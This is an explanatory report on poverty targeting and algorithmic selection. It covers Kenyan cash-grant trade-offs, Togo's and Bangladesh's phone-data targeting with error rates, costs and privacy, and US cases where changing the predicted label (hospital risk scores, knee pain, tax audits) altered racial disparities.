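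In the working-paper version, which covers 4,749 households, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) found a large trade-off between targeting the poorest households and targeting those that gain most from a grant. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most, but the grant's effect was 64% larger in the latter group. Large households and those with a middle-aged head tended to gain more, while households with a young or old head were more often among the poorest.

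The right choice between the two groups depends on welfare weights, which set how much an extra dollar counts for a poorer household compared with a richer one. In a hypothetical example, household A lives on $500 a year and would gain $100 from a grant. Household B, of the same size, lives on $900 and would gain $200. An official who counts every dollar equally would choose B. One who compares percentage gains would also choose B, but narrowly, because B gains 22% and A gains 20%. Under the more redistributive formula that Aiken and colleagues used, A's gain is worth three times B's.

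The Kenyan study tested weights ranging from counting every dollar equally to being at least as redistributive as weights based on percentage gains. Across this range, the best selection included at least as many of the highest-gaining households as of the poorest households. The 2025 article concludes that, under standard criteria, targeting deprivation alone is unattractive unless the decision-maker's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

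This result comes from one programme that made large, temporary payments, and the thatched-roof rule had already excluded many better-off households. Haushofer and colleagues also cite a study of a cash programme in Niger that found no such trade-off. Their own result also depended on the statistical method, since ordinary regression selected poorer households and greatly overestimated how much they would gain. Targeting households by how much they would gain therefore requires a randomised trial and suitable statistical methods, whereas targeting by need can be done with a survey.

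People who believe the poorest have first claim to help can accept the Kenyan estimates and still reject the conclusion. In their view, the claim depends on need, even if a better-off household would put the money to better use. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues start from a similar premise, noting that employment agencies often prioritise the people in greatest need over the best average result. Haushofer and colleagues themselves suggest that some households may be poor partly because of the same barriers that stop them from using aid well. Selecting recipients by expected gain could therefore penalise people for the disadvantages the programme is meant to address.

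Helping the households that would gain most can also widen inequality. Household A starts out consuming $400 less than household B. Helping B widens the gap to $600, while helping A narrows it to $300 but raises total consumption by less. The case for putting the poorest first is weaker when they cannot use the help, as with business training for someone who cannot run a business. One compromise is to give cash to the households that would gain most while a separate programme removes the barriers facing the poorest, but this is fair to the poorest only if someone funds the second programme.

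### What should count as poor

Both sides of this argument need a measure of poverty, and different measures identify different people as poor. A family of eight that consumes $4,000 a year has $500 per person, while a couple that consumes $1,600 has $800 per person. The couple is poorer by household total, but the family is poorer per person. A $1,000 grant would provide $500 for each member of the couple but only $125 for each member of the family.

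The choice of outcome measure affected the Kenyan results. On a food security index based on questions about experiences such as skipping meals, the poorest households seemed to gain more than others. Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to the index working like a per-person measure, on which large households show smaller gains from a grant of fixed size. When they looked at each household's total food consumption, they again found a trade-off between need and benefit.

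A household that is poor on the day of a survey may not be poor a year later, so the Kenyan researchers predicted average consumption over the period after the grants began. Most proxy means tests instead predict consumption at a single moment.

A programme must also decide whether to treat everyone below the poverty line alike. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* compares a simple count of poor households reached with this formula for the value of a grant:

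Value = [(c + b)^(1 − ρ) − c^(1 − ρ)] ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here c is what the household consumes, b is the grant, and ρ sets how much extra weight the formula gives poorer households. The paper sets ρ at 3, as Aiken and colleagues did. A $100 grant then counts about seven times as much for a household that lives on $500 as for one that lives on $1,000. Under a simple count, the two grants are equal if both households are below the poverty line. Accurate data is more valuable under the formula because finding the very poorest households counts for more, which is why the formula supported more spending on surveys in the Ethiopian simulation.

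The same simulation used the formula to examine the size of the grants. With surveys covering a fixed 20% of households, the best plan switched abruptly from large grants for a few households to smaller grants for many as the budget grew. The change was gradual when planners could also adjust spending on surveys. *Target What?* (2026), a working paper by Hanna, Breza and colleagues on the foundations of poverty targeting, also examines what programmes should target.

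### The case for universal benefits

If a programme can help everyone, α is 100% and it reaches all of the worst-off, even if its predictions are bad or some people's records are missing. Alatas, Olken and colleagues (2025) add in *Identifying Program Beneficiaries* that making everyone eligible may increase political support. In a lecture, Olken describes universal payments as comparatively simple, but notes that they need a system of unique identity numbers.

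The main objection to universal transfers is cost, since a fixed budget divided among everyone gives each poor person less. Columbia Business School's *Ending extreme poverty may cost less than you think* reports an estimate that targeted cash transfers worth 0.3% of global GDP could reduce extreme poverty to about 1%. Actual programmes have often been much less well targeted than such estimates assume. In an older review of 111 anti-poverty programmes in 47 countries, Coady, Hoddinott and Grosh found that the median programme gave its target group only 25% more than a universal allocation would have.

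If the target group is the poorest fifth of the population, a universal benefit gives it 20% of the money and a programme with that median advantage gives it 25%. A universal benefit with a budget a quarter larger would give the poorest fifth just as much, even before counting any savings on screening. Wider political support could plausibly produce an increase of that size, although the World Bank's book found little evidence that narrow benefits attract smaller budgets. The survey in the example district did much better than the median programme, and a universal benefit would need three times the budget to match it.

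## Accuracy tests of finding poor households from phone and satellite data

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Togo's government had no way of ranking households to target aid. It had no register of households' living standards, its last census (2011) had not asked about wealth, and newer surveys had reached only a small fraction of the population. It therefore used satellite images and mobile phone records to choose aid recipients. Researchers have since measured how often this approach misses poor people, first in Togo and then in Bangladesh, where they compared it with two methods that aid programmes already use.

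### Togo's emergency payments

Togo is a West African country of about eight million people, more than half of whom live below the international poverty line. In April 2020, after lockdowns had stopped many people from working, the government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe its design in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. People applied by dialling a number from any basic phone and entering their voter ID. The voter register covered about 87% of adults and recorded their occupations, so the government could pay informal workers such as hairdressers and taxi drivers. About 510,000 people in and around the capital, Lomé, received roughly $20 a month for three months.

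Paying informal workers made sense in a city under lockdown but would not single out the poorest people in the countryside. For a rural expansion with the charity GiveDirectly, the government wanted to pay people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, and to give priority to the poorest people in those cantons.

The researchers used a public wealth map to find the poorest cantons. Its makers had trained a model on household surveys and satellite images from neighbouring countries, then used it to estimate the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The researchers averaged these estimates over each canton, weighting each square by its population. The canton averages correlated at 0.57 with living standards in a household survey, so the map was informative but ranked some cantons wrongly.

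Finding the poorest people within those cantons took a second model. In September 2020, interviewers from the national statistics institute phoned mobile subscribers who seemed to live there and completed 8,915 usable interviews. A phone call was too short to measure consumption, so the model was trained to predict the score from a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from 12 facts about the household. That score explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

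Togo's two phone companies supplied metadata, which record the time, length and cell tower of each call but not what anyone said. The researchers used these to calculate around 1,000 features per subscriber, including the number of contacts, calls at night, distances travelled, and use of mobile data and mobile money. The model learned which patterns went with a low score on the proxy means test, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with that score. Much of this correlation came from geography, since a model that used only the locations of people's calls reached 0.35.

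The budget covered 29% of registrants, which put the cut-off at a predicted living standard of about $1.25 a day. According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), applicants filled out a short text-based survey on their phones, and those who qualified received five monthly payments by mobile money. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13. The rural programme later grew to 200 cantons and had paid 138,589 people by August 2021.

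### How many poor people each method missed

To test the method, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues let it choose 29% of the people in a survey and counted how many of the poorest 29% it had missed. They did the same for the alternatives. One test used the 2020 phone survey of the poorest cantons, with the proxy means test as the measure of poverty. The other simulated a national programme using a 2018–2019 household survey that had measured consumption. The exclusion errors were as follows:

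| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Lowest phone spending first | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers first | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test with a full register | no data | 37% |

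The reported 4–21% fall in exclusion errors is a relative change. In the rural programme, targeting by phone records missed 53% of the poor, while targeting by canton missed 67%. The difference is 14 percentage points, or 21% of 67. In the national simulation, the error fell from 52% to 50%, a relative fall of 4%. The 21% figure also depends on using canton targeting as the comparison. Targeting by prefecture missed fewer of the poor than targeting by canton, and compared with prefecture targeting, phone records reduced the error by 13%.

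On these figures, a programme with 60,000 recipients would reach about 28,200 poor people using phone records, compared with 23,400 using prefecture targeting and 19,800 using canton targeting. GiveDirectly gave a similar range for the gain, 4,000 to 8,000 people, when it announced an earlier version of the results. The phone method still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

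A much simpler rule, paying farm workers first, did almost as well. It would have missed 59% of the poor in the rural programme, and in the national simulation it would have missed slightly fewer than targeting by phone records. The voter register already listed occupations, and the 2018–2019 survey showed which occupations were poorest, so the government could have used this rule in 2020, though it did not consider doing so.

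Togo could have identified poor households even more accurately if it had had a complete, current household register. Phone records would have produced 9% more exclusion errors than an index of household possessions and 35% more than a proxy means test. The researchers fitted and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, so its 37% exclusion error rate is a best case that a real register several years old would not match.

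In the rural test, the phone model was trained to predict the same proxy means test that was then used to measure poverty, which might have given it an advantage. To check this, the researchers also used the proxy means test as the measure in the national simulation. Every method looked more accurate, but phone records did not improve relative to the others. Phone records more likely had a larger advantage in the rural programme because people in the 100 poorest cantons live in similarly poor places, so knowing someone's address helps less in identifying the poorest.

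### People the algorithm never scored

These error rates cover only people with phones, because nobody else could receive the money. In the 2018–2019 survey, 85% of Togolese households had a phone, but only 77% of rural ones did. The households that gave no phone number were poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person a day, against $2.56 for the others. A method can therefore rank phone owners well while leaving out some of the poorest people.

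Owning a phone did not guarantee payment either. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 27% of registered SIM cards had not been used for calls or texts in the preceding months, so the model had no data to score. Some people had probably bought a new card to apply. The algorithm identified 61% of the poor people who registered. If poor voters tried and succeeded at the same rates as everyone else, these figures imply that the programme paid about 18% of them in its first months (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61). Better prediction could have raised only the last of these three rates.

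The researchers also checked whether the algorithm treated groups differently. They compared each group's share of the people selected with its share of the poor, and looked for groups that the model consistently ranked as richer than they were. They found no systematic disadvantage for women or for any ethnic, religious or age group, although small differences remained. Geographic targeting produced the largest disparities.

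However, the check covered only heads of households with active phones. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Phone sharing reduced the effect of this gap because several people could register from one handset if each had a SIM card and a voter ID. Still, a programme can be harder for women to enter even if its algorithm treats male and female phone owners equally.

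### A randomised trial of the payments

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) tested whether the money improved people's lives, which accuracy tests cannot show. Their paper, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, reports a randomised trial of 49,083 people who had registered and qualified. Of these, 27,673 received the money immediately. The other 21,410 received the same total starting in June 2021 and did not know it was coming. In May 2021, interviewers surveyed both groups by phone without knowing who had received money, and obtained 9,511 usable responses.

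The payments improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. Both gains are small. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The gains are similar to those from other pandemic cash programmes, most of which paid slightly more. People's view of their own economic status may have improved too, but the evidence was weak. The trial found no clear effect on how much people worked, their finances or their access to health care. It also did not find that poorer recipients gained more than others, or women more than men.

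J-PAL treats these gains as a sign that the programme effectively reached vulnerable households. The trial cannot establish this, because the algorithm selected both groups. It shows that cash helped the people the algorithm chose. Another trial would be needed to test whether cash would have helped other people more, such as those a farm-worker rule would have picked.

### Why a poverty model can miss a change in poverty

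The same researchers then tried to measure the effect of the payments from phone records alone. If this worked, governments could monitor aid programmes without expensive surveys. They trained one set of models on the survey from before the programme and another on the survey from its end, then used each set to predict the wellbeing of nearly everyone in the trial.

Most of the effects disappeared when estimated from phone data. The survey showed a gain of 0.06 in food security, but the phone-based estimates were −0.003 and 0.005. For mental health, only the models trained on the final survey could produce an estimate. It was 0.03, less than half the survey's figure and at the edge of statistical significance.

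A model trained on one survey captures how richer and poorer people differ at a single moment. Someone who lives near a town, uses mobile data and has many contacts is probably better off than someone with none of these traits. But $15 a month can buy a family more food without causing it to move house or buy a smartphone. In the trial, the payments changed ten simple measures of phone use by only 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations. When the model's inputs change so little, its predictions barely change, even if people's lives have improved.

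The trial also made the task harder than it would be in a whole country. Everyone in it had a predicted living standard below the cut-off, so there was little variation to explain. The model accounted for 14% of the variation in the proxy means test among phone users in the poorest cantons, but only 5% among trial participants. For food security, the figure was below 1% in both surveys. Food security also varied much less between cantons than the proxy means test did, so canton, the model's best predictor, was of little help.

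A faulty analysis could have produced the same null result, so the researchers checked their method by using a model to predict who had received payments. With ordinary phone records, the model did little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.52). The AUC rose to 0.998 when they added mobile money transactions, which contain the payments themselves, so the method could detect a signal when the data contained one.

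Results from other countries fit this explanation. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same analysis in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation between predicted and surveyed values across the four countries:

| What the model predicted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Household possessions | 0.20 | 0.59 |
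| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Phone records were best at predicting lasting wealth and poor at predicting conditions that change from month to month. Accuracy also fell when the researchers looked only at rural or only at urban people, as it does for satellite maps, because much of what both methods detect is the difference between town and country. The 2022 Togo paper had suggested that phone data might one day identify people whose consumption had just collapsed in a crisis. That remains possible for large shocks, but the trial gives little reason to expect phone data to detect modest changes among people who are all poor.

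### Three methods compared in Bangladesh

Togo had no register in 2020, so phone records could be compared only with weak alternatives there. The Bangladesh study by Aiken and colleagues, the source of the interview prices in the earlier example, compared phone records with stronger methods. It took place in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, a poor area in the south-east that hosts many Rohingya refugees. In early 2023 the researchers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages and measured the consumption of 5,006 of them in detail. GiveDirectly then used phone records to choose about 22,000 households for transfers of roughly $300 each.

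The researchers compared three ways of finding the poorest 21% of households:

- The proxy means test predicted consumption from 45 facts, such as household size, roof material and livestock.
- The phone method predicted consumption from 1,578 features of call, text and data records, which all four local phone companies supplied.
- For the community ranking, 12 to 25 residents of a neighbourhood met and put cards representing every household in order of socioeconomic status.

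The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households, phone records 32% and the community ranking 26%. Random choice would have found 21%, so phone records achieved only about a third of the proxy means test's improvement over random choice. A model using both survey facts and phone features was no more accurate than one using survey facts alone.

Community ranking scored low partly because the researchers judged all three methods by consumption per person, although they had asked residents to consider socioeconomic status more broadly. Residents were more likely than the two models to select widows and widowers, perhaps because they knew about hardships that a consumption survey does not record. When the researchers instead judged the methods by households' own view of their position, community ranking and phone records performed about equally well.

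Lack of a phone mattered less here than in Togo. Only 4% of surveyed households had no phone, and they were no poorer than the rest. Unlike the Togo tests, the study placed every unscored household last in line, so poor households without a phone counted as errors. This may explain some of the difference between the two countries' results, but the small, uniformly poor study area probably explains more.

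### When cheap screening makes up for its errors

The proxy means test cost more to run than phone records, but in Bangladesh the difference was small compared with the budget of about $5 million. Screening 100,000 households would have cost $177,900 with the proxy means test and $46,600 with phone records. The remaining money would have paid for 21,000 grants of $229 each with the proxy means test, or $236 each with phone records. The proxy means test would still have delivered more to the poorest households, about $2.5 million (52% of 21,000 grants at $229 each) compared with $1.6 million, because it would have reached 4,200 more of them.

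The result changes when there is less money for each household screened. Let b be the budget per household screened and c the price of an interview, and ignore fixed costs. The proxy means test delivers 52% of what remains after the interviews, and phone records deliver 32% of the whole budget. The two are equal when:

0.52 × (b − c) = 0.32 × b

This gives b = 2.6 × c. If an interview costs $1.25, phone records deliver more money to the poorest households when the budget is below $3.25 per household screened. At the more typical price of $4, they do so when the budget is below $10.40.

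Aiken and colleagues calculated the break-even points with their welfare formula, which also counts grants to households just above the cut-off. They repeated the exercise with data from Togo, where the accuracy of phone records was closer to that of the proxy means test (50% against 63%). The last two columns show the budget per household screened below which phone records are the better choice:

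| Country | Price per interview | Counting money that reaches the poorest | Using the welfare formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $1.25 | $3.25 | $4 |
| Bangladesh | $4.00 | $10.40 | $15 |
| Togo | $1.25 | $6.10 | $31 |
| Togo | $4.00 | $19.40 | $51 |

The two approaches roughly agree in Bangladesh but not in Togo. Togo's programme had about $24 for each household screened. With that budget, phone records do better than a proxy means test under the welfare formula, but worse if the aim is to get as much money as possible to the poorest 29%. If a proxy means test had been available in Togo, the case for phone targeting would therefore have depended on how one values each grant.

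The researchers then compared the cash assistance budgets of 95 countries with the welfare break-even points for $4 interviews. In 66 countries the budget was above $51 per household, so the proxy means test was better on both Togo's and Bangladesh's figures. In ten it was below $15, so phone records were better on both. In the other 19, the better method depended on whether phone records would work as well as in Togo or only as well as in Bangladesh. The claim that phone targeting would be best for up to 30% of countries' programmes includes these 19 countries. Without them, the share is about 10%.

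Even that figure assumes that two countries' accuracy and one typical interview price apply everywhere. The calculation also treats each country's cash assistance as a single programme that screens every household once, but many governments run several. In Bangladesh, a government programme typically has a budget of $10–300 million and must screen 41 million households, or $0.24 to $7.30 per household. If every programme paid for its own survey at $4 per household, all of them would do better with phone records. If they shared one survey, each would pay much less, and the proxy means test could be the better choice.

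None of these calculations includes speed, which may be the strongest argument for phone records in an emergency. J-PAL reports that a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, reduced the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, and cut operating costs by 40%.

### Old models and changed behaviour

Governments often keep a household register for several years, which spreads the cost. A $4 survey that lasts three years costs $1.33 a year, and on the Bangladeshi figures that would lower the annual break-even point from about $15 to about $4 per household. But families' circumstances change. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses nine percentage points of accuracy for each year that its data age. If the Bangladeshi test declined at that rate, it would find about 34% of the poorest households after two years, hardly more than fresh phone records would. In Burkina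 Faso, according to research cited in *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance*, a proxy means test was at first more accurate than community ranking but less accurate after one year, partly because residents had given weight to traits that predicted future poverty.

Phone models also become less accurate over time. In Togo, using a model or phone records that were about 18 months out of date reduced the share of recipients who were actually poor by 10–14%, a loss nearly as large as phone targeting's advantage over geographic targeting. People had changed how they used their phones, the pandemic had changed who was poor, and a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not existed on the network a year earlier. Repeating phone targeting without this loss therefore requires paying for a new training survey. In the four-country study, most of the accuracy came from the first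 1,000 to 2,000 interviews, so such a survey costs far less than visiting every household.

Accuracy can also decline when people respond to the rules. Pritadrajati studied Indonesian cash transfers whose later rounds ranked households partly by employment. In the first year after those rounds, formal employment fell by about 8%, mainly because recipients were less likely to take formal jobs. They may have feared losing future aid if their income was visible. The effect was modest and short-lived. In Uruguay, where eligibility depended on registered earnings, formal employment also fell.

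People could make fewer calls or buy less phone credit to look poor. A rule that paid the people who spent least on their phones would encourage this, and it was also much less accurate than the full model. Novissi gave people little chance to adapt because its model used records from before registration opened. In a permanent programme, people would have time to learn or guess what counts. A model with a thousand features may be harder to manipulate, but people who cannot tell what counts against them might avoid more opportunities than necessary. Pritadrajati notes that little is known about which effect would be stronger.

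### Consent and privacy

The Togo researchers asked survey respondents for permission before linking their answers to their phone records. The model then scored every subscriber on the network, more than five million phone numbers, most of whom had never been interviewed. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure servers, but they acknowledge that outsiders can often re-identify some of the people in such data. A list of calls and cell towers can reveal where someone sleeps, works and worships. Critics also warn of "function creep", in which a government obtains phone records to distribute aid and later uses them to track dissidents or migrants.

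The researchers used stricter procedures in Bangladesh. They obtained consent from surveyed households, and phone company staff calculated the features on company premises, so neither the researchers nor the government handled the raw call records. This protects people from leaks and snooping, but it does not help them find out why they did or did not qualify.

For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Kahn, Pere and colleagues interviewed 124 villagers in rural Togo between 2021 and 2023, 32 of them specifically about data privacy. Asked what worried them, the villagers talked mainly about shame, jealousy and personal autonomy, whereas privacy specialists tend to emphasise surveillance and the concentration of power. The villagers' concerns have more to do with neighbours and relatives than with a distant government. A system that encrypts its data could satisfy the specialists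 and still cause trouble in a village if everyone can tell who received money.

The sample was small, and two of the interviewers' co-authors had helped design the targeting system. The early interviews also showed that people's agreement is weak evidence of consent if nobody has explained to them what their phone records contain. Many people could not say how they felt about the use of their records because they did not know what was in them, and some believed that the companies stored the content of their calls. The researchers had to develop pictures to explain metadata before they could hold a useful conversation.

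People in Bangladesh did not understand the phone method well either. In a follow-up survey of 1,100 households there, 45% considered the phone-based selection fair, compared with 79% for the community ranking. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this gap. The community transfers were more recent and much smaller, at about $9 instead of $300. Residents could also attend a meeting about the community transfers, whereas the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

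## Studies that re-ran past decisions after changing what the algorithm predicts

The Bangladesh study showed that a targeting method can look better or worse depending on how researchers define poverty. The choice of label matters even more when researchers train a model on it. In three American cases, researchers used past records of hospital patients, arthritic knees and tax returns, and changed what the algorithm predicted. The change shrank a racial disparity in two cases and reversed one in the third.

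### A hospital tool that predicted spending

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who should get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores, which Mullainathan later described as understating Black patients' needs.

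The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. At the academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital also asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The study linked the scores to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, then compared patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

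The score did, however, predict spending accurately for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting transport, time off work and childcare, and that distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them also play a part. Whatever the cause, a tool that predicted spending correctly would understate how sick Black patients were.

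### Two estimates of what a repair would do

Of the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that this share would rise to 46.5% if the score treated equally sick patients alike. They simulated this by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy.

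The swap measures the size of the disparity but does not forecast what a better tool would achieve. It used illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict, which no hospital would know in advance. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so very sick White patients below the cut-off remained excluded.

A separate test gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the patients, each with a different label, and tested them on the remaining third. None of the models used race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

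| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The new group accounted for more of the hospital's chronic illness but less of its spending. Such programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable costs also selected many more Black patients than the one trained on total costs. A hospital that mainly wanted to cut costs may therefore have less reason to keep predicting total cost than the group's lower spending suggests.

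Doctors did little to correct the score. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the tool's developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the developer built a prototype that kept the same data and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. It reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

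When the paper appeared, the researchers and the developer were planning an unpaid collaboration to turn the prototype into a future version of the product. The 84% therefore comes from a test on stored records, and the paper has no data on patients whom hospitals selected using a corrected score. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. The Kenyan cash grants give a reason to doubt that assumption, and re-ranking old records cannot test it.

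### Knee X-rays and patients' own reports of pain

In 2021, a team that included Obermeyer and Mullainathan also trained an algorithm to predict patients' own reports of pain instead of a medical grade. Black people with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than White people whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or their knees may be worse in ways that the usual grade misses. Radiologists assign that grade, from 0 to 4, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in White British populations.

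Treatment depends on which explanation is correct. Surgery and physical therapy can help if the cause is in the knee, but a patient under stress may need psychological or social support. A model trained to copy radiologists' grades could not settle the question, because it would learn to miss whatever the radiologists miss.

The researchers instead trained a neural network, a model well suited to images, to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. The pain score runs from 0 to 100, and on average Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then calculated how much of this gap remained between patients with equally severe X-rays:

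Explained share = 1 − (gap after adjusting for severity ÷ original gap)

Adjusting for the radiologists' grade left a gap of 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of the disparity. Adjusting for the network's score left 6.1 points, so the score explained 43%. The network also explained more of the gaps by income and education:

| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the network |
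|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network's score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education, which suggests that it did not achieve this result just by recognising a patient's race or income from the X-ray and predicting more pain for disadvantaged groups. It also outperformed the grade when trained on four recruitment sites and tested on the fifth. Networks trained without any Black patients explained much less of the racial gap than networks trained on equally large but mixed groups.

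The network probably detected physical damage that the grade does not measure, but the researchers could not identify it. Features that radiologists already record explained 73% of the variation in the network's scores. The rest may include undiscovered signs of disease as well as noise. The network predicted individual patients' pain poorly, explaining only 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, but it can still explain much of an average difference between groups.

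Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee with a high grade. The researchers simulated a rule that offered surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage by the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, but the share for lower-income patients only from 10% to 13%. The researchers kept the total number of knees classed as severely damaged the same, so the change was in which patients qualified.

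The study did not use the network in a clinic. It suggested showing doctors the score with a map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced it, but only after other researchers had confirmed the results in new groups of patients. It also had no data on how surgeons would respond or whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from an operation.

### Estimating racial disparities in tax audits

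An incorrect label can also direct scrutiny at people with little money to spare. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the largest cash-based safety-net programme in the United States, pays low- and middle-income workers, mostly through their tax refunds. In 2014 it paid families with three or more children up to $6,143. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some claimants, nearly always by post. In about two-thirds of these audits it withholds the refund until the audit ends, and a claimant who does not reply usually loses the credit.

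*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for 2014. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published it in 2025. According to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2023), the confidentiality of tax returns had made such research difficult until a 2021 presidential order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity.

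The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They started with the Black share of the population, then used Bayes' rule to adjust it according to how common each name and neighbourhood was among Black people and among everyone else. The method assumes the three are independent within each group, which is not quite true.

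These probabilities can produce two estimates of the gap in audit rates. In the first, a taxpayer with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This mixes the groups and tends to make the gap look too small. The second fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. It tends to make the gap look too large if people in mostly Black neighbourhoods face more audits for other reasons, such as low income.

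A made-up example shows both errors. Suppose two areas each have 1,000 taxpayers, 80% of them Black in the first and 20% in the second. The IRS audits 3.3% of Black taxpayers and 1.3% of the others in the first area, and 3% and 1% in the second. The true gap in audit rates across both areas is about 2.2 percentage points, but the first method gives 0.9 and the second gives 2.5.

With Y for whether the IRS audited someone, B for whether the person is Black, b for the estimated probability and D for the true gap, the two estimates in a very large sample are:

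First estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

Second estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

E[Cov(Y, B | b)] is positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. E[Cov(Y, b | B)] is positive if audits become more common as that probability rises among taxpayers of the same race. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers tested this on about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voter files, which include self-reported race. Both were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

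The first method estimated an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Across both methods, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. This is partly because they claim the EITC more often, but even among claimants they were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited. The difference among claimants accounted for about 70% of the total gap in the main calculation, and 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing the gap.

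### Which kind of error the tax agency looked for

Black claimants might have faced more audits because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audit records are not enough to test this explanation because they do not show what an audit of an unselected return would have found, which is known as the selective labels problem. But the IRS also audits a small random sample of returns in great detail, and Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 of these audits to supply the missing information. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, Black claimants still faced more audits.

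The researchers then used the random audits to simulate different selection rules. Each rule audited 1.45% of claimants, as the IRS had done, but ranked them by a different label. The main IRS programme for choosing EITC audits looks for people who have claimed credits to which they are not entitled. The alternative was to look for the largest total amount of underreported tax, whatever the source. The table gives audit rates from the first, more cautious method of estimating race:

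| How the IRS would choose claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Perfect knowledge of total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

When the algorithm predicted overclaimed credits, it selected Black claimants for audit more often than other claimants, by almost the same margin as in the actual audits. When it predicted total underreporting instead, other claimants were nearly four times as likely as Black claimants to be selected.

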